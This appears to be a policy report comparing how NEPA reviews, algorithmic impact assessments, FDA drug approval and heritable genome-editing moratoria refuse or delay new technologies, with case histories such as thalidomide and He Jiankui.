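NEPA's critics say the United States has the opposite problem, because opponents can use a law with no veto to kill projects. Schiff and Yates, lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates against government regulation, argue that some lower courts turned a duty to write a report into a powerful tool for defeating infrastructure. A memo from the House Natural Resources Committee (2024), whose majority wanted to cut NEPA back, gives 4.2 years as the average length of a lawsuit over an impact statement. In Bloomberg Law, lawyers who had represented mining interests cite a gold mine in Alaska where NEPA reviews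 and lawsuits delayed production by 17 years.

A temporary win in court can be enough to stop a project. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* counts 18 NEPA cases in the Supreme Court, and environmental plaintiffs lost all of them. But they were the respondents each time, which means they had won in the court below. Construction of the Utah railway still had not begun when the Supreme Court ruled, almost three and a half years after the Board approved it. The ski resort on Sandy Butte was never built, although its developer had won. NEPA wasn't necessarily the reason, since a resort can fail for many others over such a long period.

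Suppose a developer expects a profit of $20 million and spends $5 million a year on loans, land and staff while a lawsuit runs. A 4.2-year lawsuit would cost $21 million, more than the expected profit, so the developer would be better off giving up at the start. A project with an expected profit of $60 million would still be profitable after the same lawsuit, even if it did ten times as much damage. Delay therefore stops projects with thin margins or impatient investors, whether or not they are harmful. Wind farms and power lines can be as vulnerable as oil wells, which helps to explain why renewable energy companies joined the oil industry in asking Congress for a change.

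Under the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a US court that finds a flawed environmental study can send it back for correction but can no longer cancel the project's approval. The Senate passed the act 62–33 and the House 249–176, and President Trump signed it on 3 December 2026. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), opponents now have 150 days to sue, down from up to six years, and only those who commented during the review can do so. Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

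The change in what courts can do matters more than the deadline. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo opposing the bill as introduced, Bookbinder (2026) points out that 150 days is plenty of time for a group that has followed the review. He objects that the approval stays in force while the agency corrects its study, and that courts can't temporarily halt a project for breaking NEPA. A lawsuit then poses no risk to the project, so the agency has little reason to do the study well. In *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, written for the environmental law group Earthjustice, Sankar (2026) likewise expects NEPA to become virtually impossible to enforce.

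Bookbinder also concedes that courts had already grown reluctant to cancel permits over a poor study, because the agency would probably reach the same result and cancellation would only delay it. By his account, delay was becoming less likely to stop a project even before Congress acted. He thinks faster reviews will also have a drawback, because long reviews gave local groups time to organise and persuade the public. This political influence did not depend on winning in court.

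The Senate's version also made it harder to revoke a permit, as Geman (2026) reported in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*. Renewable energy groups and Democrats wanted this because the Trump administration had put up barriers to renewable projects. For a technology whose harms appear late, though, the power to withdraw a permit can be as important as the power to deny one. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) would also have written the Methow Valley ruling into NEPA, in a clause stating that nothing in the Act "mandates a particular outcome".

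### Algorithmic impact assessments

Early proposals to review automated systems borrowed this model. In 2017 the law professor Andrew Selbst proposed that police departments publish an "algorithmic impact statement", based on the statements NEPA requires, before they adopt software that predicts crime. The next year the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed a similar process for public agencies generally. An *algorithmic impact assessment* is a study of how an automated system could affect people, and the organisation that wants to use the system usually carries it out. Kaminski treats such assessments as a typical tool of risk regulation.

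Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, allows an impact assessment to end in a refusal. A federal department that wants software to make or support decisions about people must fill in a questionnaire, which places the system at one of four impact levels, and publish the result. Higher levels require more outside review, explanation and human involvement. A level three system also needs approval from the department's top official. A level four system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, which can refuse even if the department has met every other requirement.

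However, whether the Treasury Board is involved depends on the department's own answers. Level four begins above 75 percent of the maximum impact score, and a department that reports enough safeguards gets a 15 percent deduction. A system that scores 80 percent before the deduction therefore drops to level three, where the department's top official makes the decision. The safeguards may well justify this, but a promise of better conditions has then moved the decision on whether to proceed to someone closer to the project.

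A 2024 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget required US federal agencies to complete an impact assessment, testing and other safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety, and to stop using any system that did not comply by December 2024. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept a duty to discontinue non-compliant "high-impact" uses, and gave agencies a year to put the safeguards in place. Both versions allow an agency's chief AI officer to grant waivers.

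A duty to stop mostly enforces conditions rather than refusing a system outright, because an agency that completes the required steps may carry on. The 2024 memorandum came closer to refusal where it required agencies to stop using a system if its risks remained unacceptable after mitigation, but the agency that wanted the system also judged those risks. The Forest Service was in much the same position when it assessed a ski resort on a site that its own earlier study had recommended as the best in the state.

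The Canadian and American rules cover only the government's own use of AI, so a company could still sell other buyers a system that failed them. Under European data protection law, however, a company that plans a high-risk use of personal data must first assess the impact, and must consult the data protection authority if it can't reduce the risk. The authority can ban the planned use if it concludes that the use would break the law.

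## How does medicines approval refuse a drug, and what makes the refusal hold?

American drug law is a form of *approval regulation*, which forbids the sale of a product until its maker has run required tests and an agency has approved it based on the results. This default is the opposite of NEPA's, so the FDA can keep a new medicine off the market by doing nothing. The FDA turns down many applications on first review, but far more drugs fail before their makers apply.

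### From the first trial to a decision

A company usually starts by testing a new compound in the laboratory and on animals. If the results are good enough, it sends them to the FDA with a plan for trials in people. Under U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the trial may begin 30 days later unless the FDA puts it on hold. The default is therefore looser for testing a drug than for selling it, since the FDA's silence allows the company to start the trial but not to sell the drug.

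Human trials normally have three phases. In phase I, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find out how the body handles it and which doses are toxic. In phase II, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, usually assigned at random. The company can ask the FDA to agree in writing on the design of its main trials. Once testing begins, the agency can depart from that agreement without the company's consent only if an essential scientific problem emerges.

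The company then applies for approval, with full reports of its trials, a description of how it makes the drug, and a proposed label. The FDA can refuse to review an application that is too incomplete. It sent 103 of these refusal letters between 2008 and 2017, and a refusal can delay approval by a year and a half, according to Citeline's *FDA Refuse-To-File Decisions Are Rare*.

The FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application, or six for a priority drug. Its reviewers analyse the trial data themselves, and inspectors may visit the factory. The FDA then either approves the drug or sends a *complete response letter*, a notice that it will not approve the application as it stands. The letter describes the problems, and the company can fix them and resubmit, withdraw the application, or ask for a hearing. The statute also provides for a formal order of refusal after a hearing,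 but companies seldom take the dispute that far.

### What the evidence has to show

The statute gives seven grounds for refusal, and the FDA must refuse a drug if any of them applies. One is that tests don't show that the drug is safe, and another is that the agency has too little information to tell. The FDA must therefore refuse a drug if the evidence on its safety is inconclusive. But it must approve a drug if none of the grounds applies, so it can't refuse one for being expensive or for resembling drugs already on sale.

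Another ground for refusal is a lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The statute defines such evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The FDA long read this as normally requiring two trials, according to STAT, a health news outlet.

Requiring a second trial greatly reduces the risk of approving a useless drug. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial by luck. One in 40 useless drugs will then pass one trial, but only one in 1,600 will pass two. The number that reach patients also depends on how many useless drugs companies test. If ten of every 100 drugs in trials work, and a working drug passes a trial 90 percent of the time, nine working drugs and about two useless ones will pass a single trial. If 50 of the 100 work, 45 working drugs and about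 one useless one will pass. A second trial would remove nearly all the useless drugs in both cases, but also a tenth of the working drugs that passed the first.

No drug is completely safe, so in practice "safe" means the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients named on the label. The FDA considers how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how large and certain the benefit is, and whether doctors can manage the risks. It has no formula for combining these factors. A drug that causes dangerous infections may be acceptable for a fatal cancer but not for headaches.

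People can also disagree about which benefits count. In November 2026 the FDA refused ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics that had delayed tumour growth in its main trial. The agency would not overlook the drug's initial failure to extend survival, according to *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (Gardner, 2026). Summit replied that no approved treatment for these patients had shown a statistically significant survival benefit either (Hobbs, 2026, *Watchdog Wednesday*).

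### How the FDA got its veto

In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of a drug's safety before selling it. The FDA had 60 days to object. If it didn't, the drug went on sale automatically. Smithsonian Magazine reports that this happened at least once.

In 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA, found that the application relied on doctors' testimonials instead of sound clinical data. A Merrell executive pressed her with phone calls, letters and visits, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Kelsey kept asking for more evidence, which restarted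 the 60-day review period several times, as an FDA historian explained in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

By late 1961 thalidomide was known to cause severe birth defects, and Merrell gave up its application. The drug had harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Kelsey only had to keep the application open until there was evidence of the danger, without having to prove it herself. That evidence emerged because patients in other countries were taking the drug. If every country had waited, the danger might have stayed hidden for longer, unless better tests had revealed it.

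Her refusal also did not stop Merrell from distributing the drug. While the application was pending, the company gave about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called investigational use, which the law hardly regulated. Some babies in the United States were born with defects as a result.

U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) dealt with both weaknesses. A company now had to wait for a positive approval, however long the FDA took, and the government could set conditions on human trials, such as prior animal tests and proper records. The amendments also required proof that a drug works, which became the main hurdle for new drugs, although it would not have stopped thalidomide, an effective sedative.

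Congress applied the new standard to older drugs too. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973) concerned one of them, Lutrexin. Under the 1938 law the FDA could judge only safety, so it had let Lutrexin onto the market despite telling the company that its studies did not justify its claims. After 1962 the FDA moved to withdraw the drug. By 1984 it had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 older products ineffective.

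### Where drugs fail

The best-known estimate of how many drugs pass each stage comes from two data companies and the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association. It covers 2011 to 2020 and counts a drug separately for each disease its maker tests it against.

| Stage | Share that moves on | Left from 1,000 that enter trials |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.0% | 520 |
| Phase II | 28.9% | 150 |
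| Phase III | 57.8% | 87 |
| Application to the FDA | 90.6% | 79 |

Of the 921 that fail, about 913 fail before the company applies. Phase II eliminates the largest share because it is usually the first real test of whether the drug works. The law didn't cause all of these failures, but a company whose phase III trial shows no benefit knows that the FDA can't lawfully approve the drug, so it has little reason to apply. The FDA's veto therefore works mostly through the trials the agency requires. Carpenter argues that these trials also account for most of the cost of approval regulation, and that the decision itself adds much less.

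The 90.6 percent in the table includes drugs that the FDA refused at first and later approved. In *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (2014), Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA studied 302 applications for drugs with new active ingredients, submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them the first time and 73.5 percent eventually. The eventual rate is lower than the figure in the table, which covers a later period and also includes new versions of old ingredients.

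Of the 151 drugs that failed the first time, 71 later won approval, with a median delay of 435 days. Safety problems were about equally common among drugs that were later approved (52 percent) and those that never were (54 percent). Effectiveness problems were much more common among the drugs that were never approved (76 percent, against 39 percent). A company can sometimes resolve a safety concern with more data or a narrower label, but it can do little if the drug is ineffective.

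First-round refusals are still common. An analysis by the consultancy Avalere Health, reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, found that 37 percent of drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) were refused with a complete response letter in the 2018–2022 review cycle. In 2025 the FDA approved 58 novel drugs, close to the ten-year average of 56. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Inconsistency?* attributes the near-average total to a high refusal rate among an unusually large number of applications. For new neuroscience drugs, refusals outnumbered approvals.

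### What the refusal letters show

Until 2025 the public mostly had to rely on companies' accounts of why the FDA had refused their drugs. In a 2015 study of 61 refusal letters, FDA researchers found that companies' press releases mentioned only 14 percent of the agency's statements about what was wrong.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 refusal letters for applications from 2020 to 2024. This first batch covered drugs that had since been approved, so it over-represented problems that companies could fix. The FDA later added letters about drugs it still hadn't approved. IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, counted 458 letters released by mid-August 2026. The FDA paused publication for about three months in 2026 after an anonymous drug company filed a petition. However, it has posted both of the prominent refusals from November, which were for ivonescimab and deramiocel. Deramiocel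 treats a muscle-wasting disease, and the FDA had already refused it once.

The FDA sometimes refuses a drug because of problems with the factory rather than the medicine. In August 2026 it again turned down Dasynoc, a leukaemia drug, over concerns about the contract manufacturer (Kansteiner, 2026, *Xspray's Dasynoc approval bid foiled again by FDA's manufacturer concerns*). A company can solve such a problem by repairing the factory or finding another, so this kind of refusal is much like a condition. A refusal is less like a condition when the FDA asks for a new phase III trial, because the trial may take years and may fail.

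### Why a refusal holds

A drug stays illegal to sell during any dispute over its refusal, so a company can't outlast the FDA the way an opponent could sometimes outlast a developer under NEPA. Suing suspends the refusal only if the court orders it, and the court must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. In a dispute about effectiveness, a company normally can't get a hearing without adequate and well-controlled studies.

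Vanda Pharmaceuticals tried for years to get its sleep drug Hetlioz approved for jet lag. In 2025 a federal appeals court set aside the FDA's refusal because the agency had not properly justified denying the company a hearing. The company still couldn't market the drug for jet lag, and BioWorld reported in January 2026 that the FDA had rejected it again.

Refusals are also easy to enforce. Carpenter points out that the FDA regulates an identifiable molecule from an identifiable company and usually knows where the company makes and tests it. Pharmacies and insurers know which drugs have approval, and selling an unapproved drug is a crime.

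However, the FDA can reverse its own refusals. In May 2025 it refused elamipretide, a drug for a rare inherited heart and muscle disease, then approved it four months later on a lower standard of evidence. In February 2026 it agreed to review an mRNA flu vaccine from Moderna that it had at first refused to consider. The law makes a refusal hard for a company to overcome but easy for the FDA to reconsider, and the agency may do so in response to better arguments or to pressure.

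The main limit on the FDA's power is *off-label* prescribing. The agency can keep a new molecule out of use almost completely, but once it has approved a drug for one use, doctors may generally prescribe it for others. The FDA has refused to approve Hetlioz for jet lag, but doctors can still prescribe it for that because it is approved for other sleep disorders. The company may not promote it for jet lag. David Radley and colleagues estimated in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006) that 21 percent of prescriptions for common drugs in 2001 were off-label, and that 73 percent of those had little or no scientific support.

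### Approval with conditions

The FDA also often sets conditions. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, on terms meant to prevent any pregnant woman from taking it. Only registered doctors could prescribe the drug, only registered pharmacies could dispense it, and women who might become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests. Since 2007 the FDA has had general authority to require programmes like this. The power to refuse helps the FDA impose such conditions, because a company that rejects them gets no approval.

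*Accelerated approval*, which the FDA introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before showing that patients live longer or feel better. The company can instead show an effect on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measure such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

These trials often fail to confirm that a drug benefits patients. Ian Liu and colleagues, in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had confirmed a clinical benefit for only 43 percent, although the FDA had converted 63 percent to regular approval.

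Getting an ineffective drug off the market can also take years. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial failed in 2019 and the agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, but Makena stayed on sale until 2023. An approved drug stays on the market by default, so delay worked in Makena's favor. The agency must normally give notice and offer a hearing before withdrawing an approval. The health secretary can suspend one immediately if there is an imminent hazard to public health, but may not delegate that decision. In 2022 Congress sped up the withdrawal of accelerated approvals and let the FDA require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug.

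The European Union's *conditional marketing authorisation* also lets a company sell a drug for an unmet medical need on incomplete evidence, but it lasts only a year, so the company has to keep applying for renewal. In principle, this keeps the burden of proof on the company, but renewal decisions can take a long time too. The EU's scientific committee first advised against renewing Translarna, another drug for a muscle-wasting disease, in September 2023. The European Commission sent the question back for further review and did not end the authorisation until March 2025.

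### Does approval keep good drugs from patients?

The best-known criticism of the 1962 amendments is Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He found that about 40 new drugs were introduced each year in the decade before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. Using the earlier relationship between drug sales and new drugs, he estimated that the number would have stayed near 40 without the amendments. He also argued that requiring proof of effectiveness had benefited patients little, because few ineffective drugs had succeeded before 1962, as doctors soon stopped prescribing them. He estimated that the net cost was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

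One reply is that the law wasn't the only cause of the decline. Henry Grabowski and colleagues (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that regulation did serious damage, though less than a before-and-after comparison implies. In its review of older drugs, the FDA also found that about 30 percent did not work as claimed, which counts against Peltzman's claim that the market had already dealt with ineffective drugs.

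Kelsey blocked thalidomide under the 1938 law, so the case isn't conclusive evidence for the amendments. Peltzman's critics need to show that requiring proof of effectiveness did more good than harm, and the ineffective older drugs are better evidence for that.

In the 1970s many drugs reached Europe years before the United States, which critics called the *drug lag*. The gap has since largely reversed. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2012) found that the FDA's median review of new drugs between 2001 and 2010 took 322 days, against 366 at the European Medicines Agency. Of the drugs that both approved, 64 percent reached the American market first. But faster review does little to address Peltzman's other concern, that some drugs are never developed because the trials cost too much.

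The right standard of evidence probably differs by disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Leah Isakov and colleagues (2019) weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. They found that the usual 2.5 percent limit on false positives was far too strict for deadly diseases with no good treatment and too lenient for some milder conditions.

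### Looser evidence rules since 2025

In February 2026 the FDA moved to ask for less evidence. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, and its head of biologics, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default for new drugs. They noted in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that the law had allowed this since 1997. Confirmatory evidence can include animal studies, results from similar drugs, or data on how the drug works.

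Even before the change, more than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had only one main trial, according to BioPharma Dive, and many of these were for cancer or rare diseases. AJMC, a managed-care journal, points out that the change matters most for drugs against common diseases. These drugs may go to millions of people, so a mistake could harm more of them, and companies can more easily find enough patients for a second trial.

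In June 2026 the FDA put the one-trial approach into draft guidance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the agency might accept a result that misses the 2.5 percent limit if other evidence for the drug is strong, and might demand a stricter limit if the drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial. The calculation above follows the same reasoning, since more useless drugs passed a single trial when fewer of the tested drugs worked. The law firm also thinks the guidance could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial.

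The FDA has not become uniformly more lenient. An analyst quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* found the new one-trial default inconsistent with recent refusals that asked for more evidence. Atara Biotherapeutics complained in January 2026 that the FDA had refused its cancer treatment Ebvallo after confirming that the trial design was adequate. Such reversals weaken one benefit of approval regulation, because companies have less reason to run the trials the FDA asks for if it may not accept them later.

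Makary also created vouchers that promised some companies a decision within one or two months. Representative Diana DeGette, a Democrat, objected at a hearing in July that the programme had no predefined criteria and simply rewarded alignment with the administration's priorities. She also criticised the elimination of 3,500 FDA jobs and said that the agency had lost both senior leaders and rank-and-file scientists amid low morale (DeGette, 2026, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). The FDA had awarded 22 vouchers by the time Makary left in May 2026 and has awarded none since, though the health department maintains that the programme continues, according to McGovern (2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*).

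Congress did not change the standard of substantial evidence when the FDA moved from asking for two trials to asking for one, and the FDA could return to two without a new law. Statute gives the agency its power to refuse a drug, but how much evidence a company needs to avoid a refusal depends a good deal on who runs the agency.

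## What can a moratorium on heritable genome editing do that product approval cannot?

Many governments banned all heritable genome editing before anyone had a product to offer, as some campaigners now propose for superintelligence. Such a ban can rest on social objections that a drug regulator has no authority to consider, and it can rule out the first human trial as well as the first sale. But several of the best-known moratoria were only requests, and in 2018 a scientist in China announced that he had created gene-edited babies despite them.

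### Editing an embryo

*Heritable genome editing* means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo that will become a child, who can then pass the change on. Ordinary gene therapy changes other cells, such as those in the blood or liver, so a mistake normally affects only the patient. In 2023 the FDA approved the first therapy made with the gene-editing tool CRISPR to treat sickle cell disease.

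CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen point, and scientists then try to use the cell's repair process to rewrite the sequence there. To edit an embryo, a clinic would inject CRISPR into an egg along with the sperm during in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that the cut can land in the wrong place and that the repair can delete DNA. Occasionally a whole chromosome goes missing. Newer methods such as *base editing*, which rewrites DNA without cutting through both strands, leave fewer ways for the repair to go wrong. But editing often changes only some of an embryo's cells, a problem called *mosaicism*. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it can't be sure about the rest.

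Few couples need heritable genome editing to have a healthy child. Most people who carry a genetic disease can already use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo, so editing matters mainly when every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders that estimated fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. India may have up to 200 couples who would be certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands who would be certain to pass on sickle cell disease. Max Berry, a co-founder of Nucleostream, concluded from the small medical demand that the technique is only for enhancement, such as making children taller or smarter. Experts doubt that it would work for intelligence, which depends on a great many genes.

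### What case-by-case approval would miss

Ordinary drugs are tested on people who agree to take them and can usually stop. A trial of embryo editing would have to create children who could not consent, and finding out whether the edit was safe could take their lifetimes or longer. If the trial went badly, the regulator could refuse to approve the product, but the children would still carry the edit and could pass it on. A refusal therefore has to come before the first trial to be fully effective. The FDA can put a trial on hold, but mostly because of risks to the participants or problems with the quality of the study, so a company that dealt with those problems could begin.

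Case-by-case approval can also miss harms that appear only when many people use a product. Suppose an edit makes a child taller but carries a medical risk. Being taller than other people benefits the child by 10 units, and the risk harms the child by 3. A regulator looking at one family sees a net gain of 7. But if every family uses the edit, no child gains a height advantage, and each is left with only the harm of 3. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that he expects many parents would use such edits reluctantly. He gave the example of a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and feels obliged to change a future child's skin colour.

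This argument is much weaker for a fatal disease, because a child who avoids the disease benefits whatever other families do. A regulator could in principle approve edits for diseases and refuse the rest, but off-label use makes this difficult. If the FDA approved a cholesterol-lowering edit for families with a severe inherited disorder, doctors might offer it to families without the disorder.

### Statements, a treaty and national bans

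Scientists had paused research before, in 1974, when a group of prominent biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. Many scientists still regard Asilomar as a model of self-regulation, but in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Sheila Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha call it a poor model for governing gene editing. The conference dealt mainly with laboratory safety and set aside broader questions about how society should use genetic engineering.

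The first international summit on human gene editing was held in Washington in December 2015. In a non-binding statement, its organising committee said that clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. No clinical trial could satisfy the second condition.

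Laws on heritable genome editing are older than CRISPR, which scientists first described as a gene-editing tool in 2012. *Gene-edited babies*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, recounts how policymakers in dozens of countries came to support gene therapy for sick people while putting heritable changes off limits. The main treaty is the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, which binds about 30 countries. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. It therefore rules out editing an embryo to prevent disease as well as for enhancement. Britain and Germany never ratified the convention but have bans of their own.

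A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and none expressly permitted it.

### How a budget clause turned drug approval into a ban

The United States has no permanent statute against heritable editing. Instead, for about a decade, Congress has attached a clause of roughly 100 words to the annual spending bill that funds the FDA. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in the House bill for the 2027 fiscal year. That version would bar the FDA from spending money to receive an application for a trial involving an embryo intentionally given a heritable modification, and would prevent any such application from taking effect.

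Under the budget clause, an application counts as never received, so the 30-day wait before a trial can begin never starts. Running the trial without the FDA's permission would be illegal. The clause turns an approval regime into a ban without changing the rest of drug law, and nobody has to show that a particular edit is dangerous. A company can't overcome the ban with better data, because the FDA isn't allowed to consider it.

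The clause also blocks some uses that other countries have accepted. In 2015 the British Parliament allowed clinics to replace a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, with healthy ones from a donor's egg. Mitochondria contain a little DNA of their own, which daughters can pass on. Eight babies had been born through the British programme by July 2025. The FDA cannot consider a trial of the same treatment, however strong the British results are. Parliament decided on this use separately and kept its ban on editing the DNA in an embryo's nucleus.

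The ban lapses unless Congress renews it in each year's spending bill. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the clause out of its draft, and the full committee restored it a few weeks later. The ban also doesn't apply to privately funded laboratory research on embryos that will not be implanted, or to clinics outside the United States.

### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV rely on to infect cells, because the girls' father had the virus. Clinics could already reliably prevent infection in such cases by washing the father's sperm before fertilisation, so the edit offered little medical benefit. The experiment met neither condition in the 2015 statement. It also broke Chinese rules for fertility clinics, which prohibited such editing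 but set no specific criminal penalty for it.

A court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him 3 million yuan. He and two collaborators had forged ethics documents, according to *Build-A-Baby* in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics. A norm that relied on researchers to seek honest ethical review could do little to stop someone who faked it. *Evolved Eugenics and Reinforcement of “Othering”* similarly argues that the consensus against heritable editing had no legal force and depended on the good faith of scientists.

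The norm may still have discouraged others. He Jiankui's experiment is the only publicly known case in which edited embryos led to births. But scientists who might have copied him also had his prison sentence to consider, and the technique was unreliable, so we can't tell how much of the restraint came from the norm. China chose not to rely on the norm and in 2021 made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

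### From "whether" to "how"

Expert committees had begun to describe acceptable uses before He's announcement. In 2017 the US National Academies recommended allowing clinical trials only for a serious disease with no reasonable alternative, and only if the edit produced a version of the gene that was already common and known to be harmless. Researchers would have to follow the children and later generations, and regulators would need a way to stop the practice from spreading to other uses. Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics reached a similar position in 2018, as *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* recounts.

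He Jiankui's announcement came just before the second international summit, in Hong Kong. In a statement reproduced in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the organising committee judged clinical trials still too risky but thought it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. In 2020 a commission of the US academies and Britain's Royal Society described such a pathway. It recommended limiting the first uses to serious single-gene diseases, for couples with little or no chance of having an unaffected child otherwise. It also said no one should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could edit embryos precisely and reliably, and found it "difficult to envision" a method of checking every cell. The commission left each country to decide, after public debate, whether to permit the practice.

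In The Hastings Center's *Scientists Disagree About the Ethics and Governance of Human Germline Editing*, Baylis and Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society object that scientists skipped the main question, which is whether it is acceptable to alter the genomes of future generations. They argue that asking how to proceed ethically makes sense only after people have decided this. They point to a *Science* editorial in which the presidents of three national academies asked for "broad scientific consensus", whereas the 2015 statement had asked for societal consensus. Hurlbut (2019), in *Human genome editing*, likewise warns that the scientific response to the twins should not pre-empt a wider public discussion.

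*Gene Editing* (2021) defends the work on pathways to clinical use, arguing that nobody can judge whether gene editing is desirable or permissible without a model of what responsible use would look like. The argument is persuasive for a particular use. A parliament deciding whether to allow editing to prevent sickle cell disease would want to know which couples would qualify, how clinics would test the embryos, and who would monitor the children's health.

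A pathway is less useful to people whose objections no safeguard could meet, such as those who think parents should never choose their descendants' genes, because they don't need the details of a trial to decide. Committees can work out those details without treating permission as the next step, but only if societal consensus remains a separate condition. The editorial in *Science* weakened that condition. In 2023 the organisers of the third summit effectively restored it when they cited the unfinished public debate as a reason against clinical use, alongside the lack of evidence for safety and effectiveness.

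However, broad societal consensus is hard to recognise. The 2015 statement did not specify who would have to agree or how to measure agreement. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, majorities in all 20 favoured gene editing to treat a serious condition that a baby would have at birth, but majorities in 16 of them also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. A 2019 article on Medical Xpress raises the question of whether a moratorium should also need broad societal consensus, since it may deprive people of the benefits of research. If the public is divided, the outcome depends on which rule applies in the absence of consensus. A moratorium that requires consensus before anyone may proceed puts the burden on those who want to edit embryos, and it stays in place as long as people disagree.

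### Five years, then ten

In March 2019 Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and 15 other researchers called for a global moratorium on clinical uses of heritable editing. Science News' *Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies* reported that it would last about five years. Governments would voluntarily pledge to observe it. Afterwards, a country could allow a particular use once it had given public notice, taken part in international consultation, evaluated the case openly and found broad consensus among its own people. The proposal did not cover laboratory research or ordinary gene therapy, as BioSpace's *Leading Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Specific Types of CRISPR Editing* explains.

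The US National Institutes of Health backed the call for a moratorium, but biologists were divided. *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019) noted that a letter in the same issue of *Nature* set out the US academies' plans without mentioning a moratorium. The proposed five-year moratorium would have ended in March 2024, and governments had not adopted the proposed global pledge by then.

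Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, doubted that either a moratorium or conventional law would achieve its aims. They preferred building an evolving consensus among people working in the field and using existing, indirect means of regulation. Patents are one possible means. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and a related method, told Undark that its written licences for CRISPR technologies prohibit any use for human germline modification. The prohibition could deter a company that needs a licence, but non-profit institutions and government agencies don't need a written licence for internal research.

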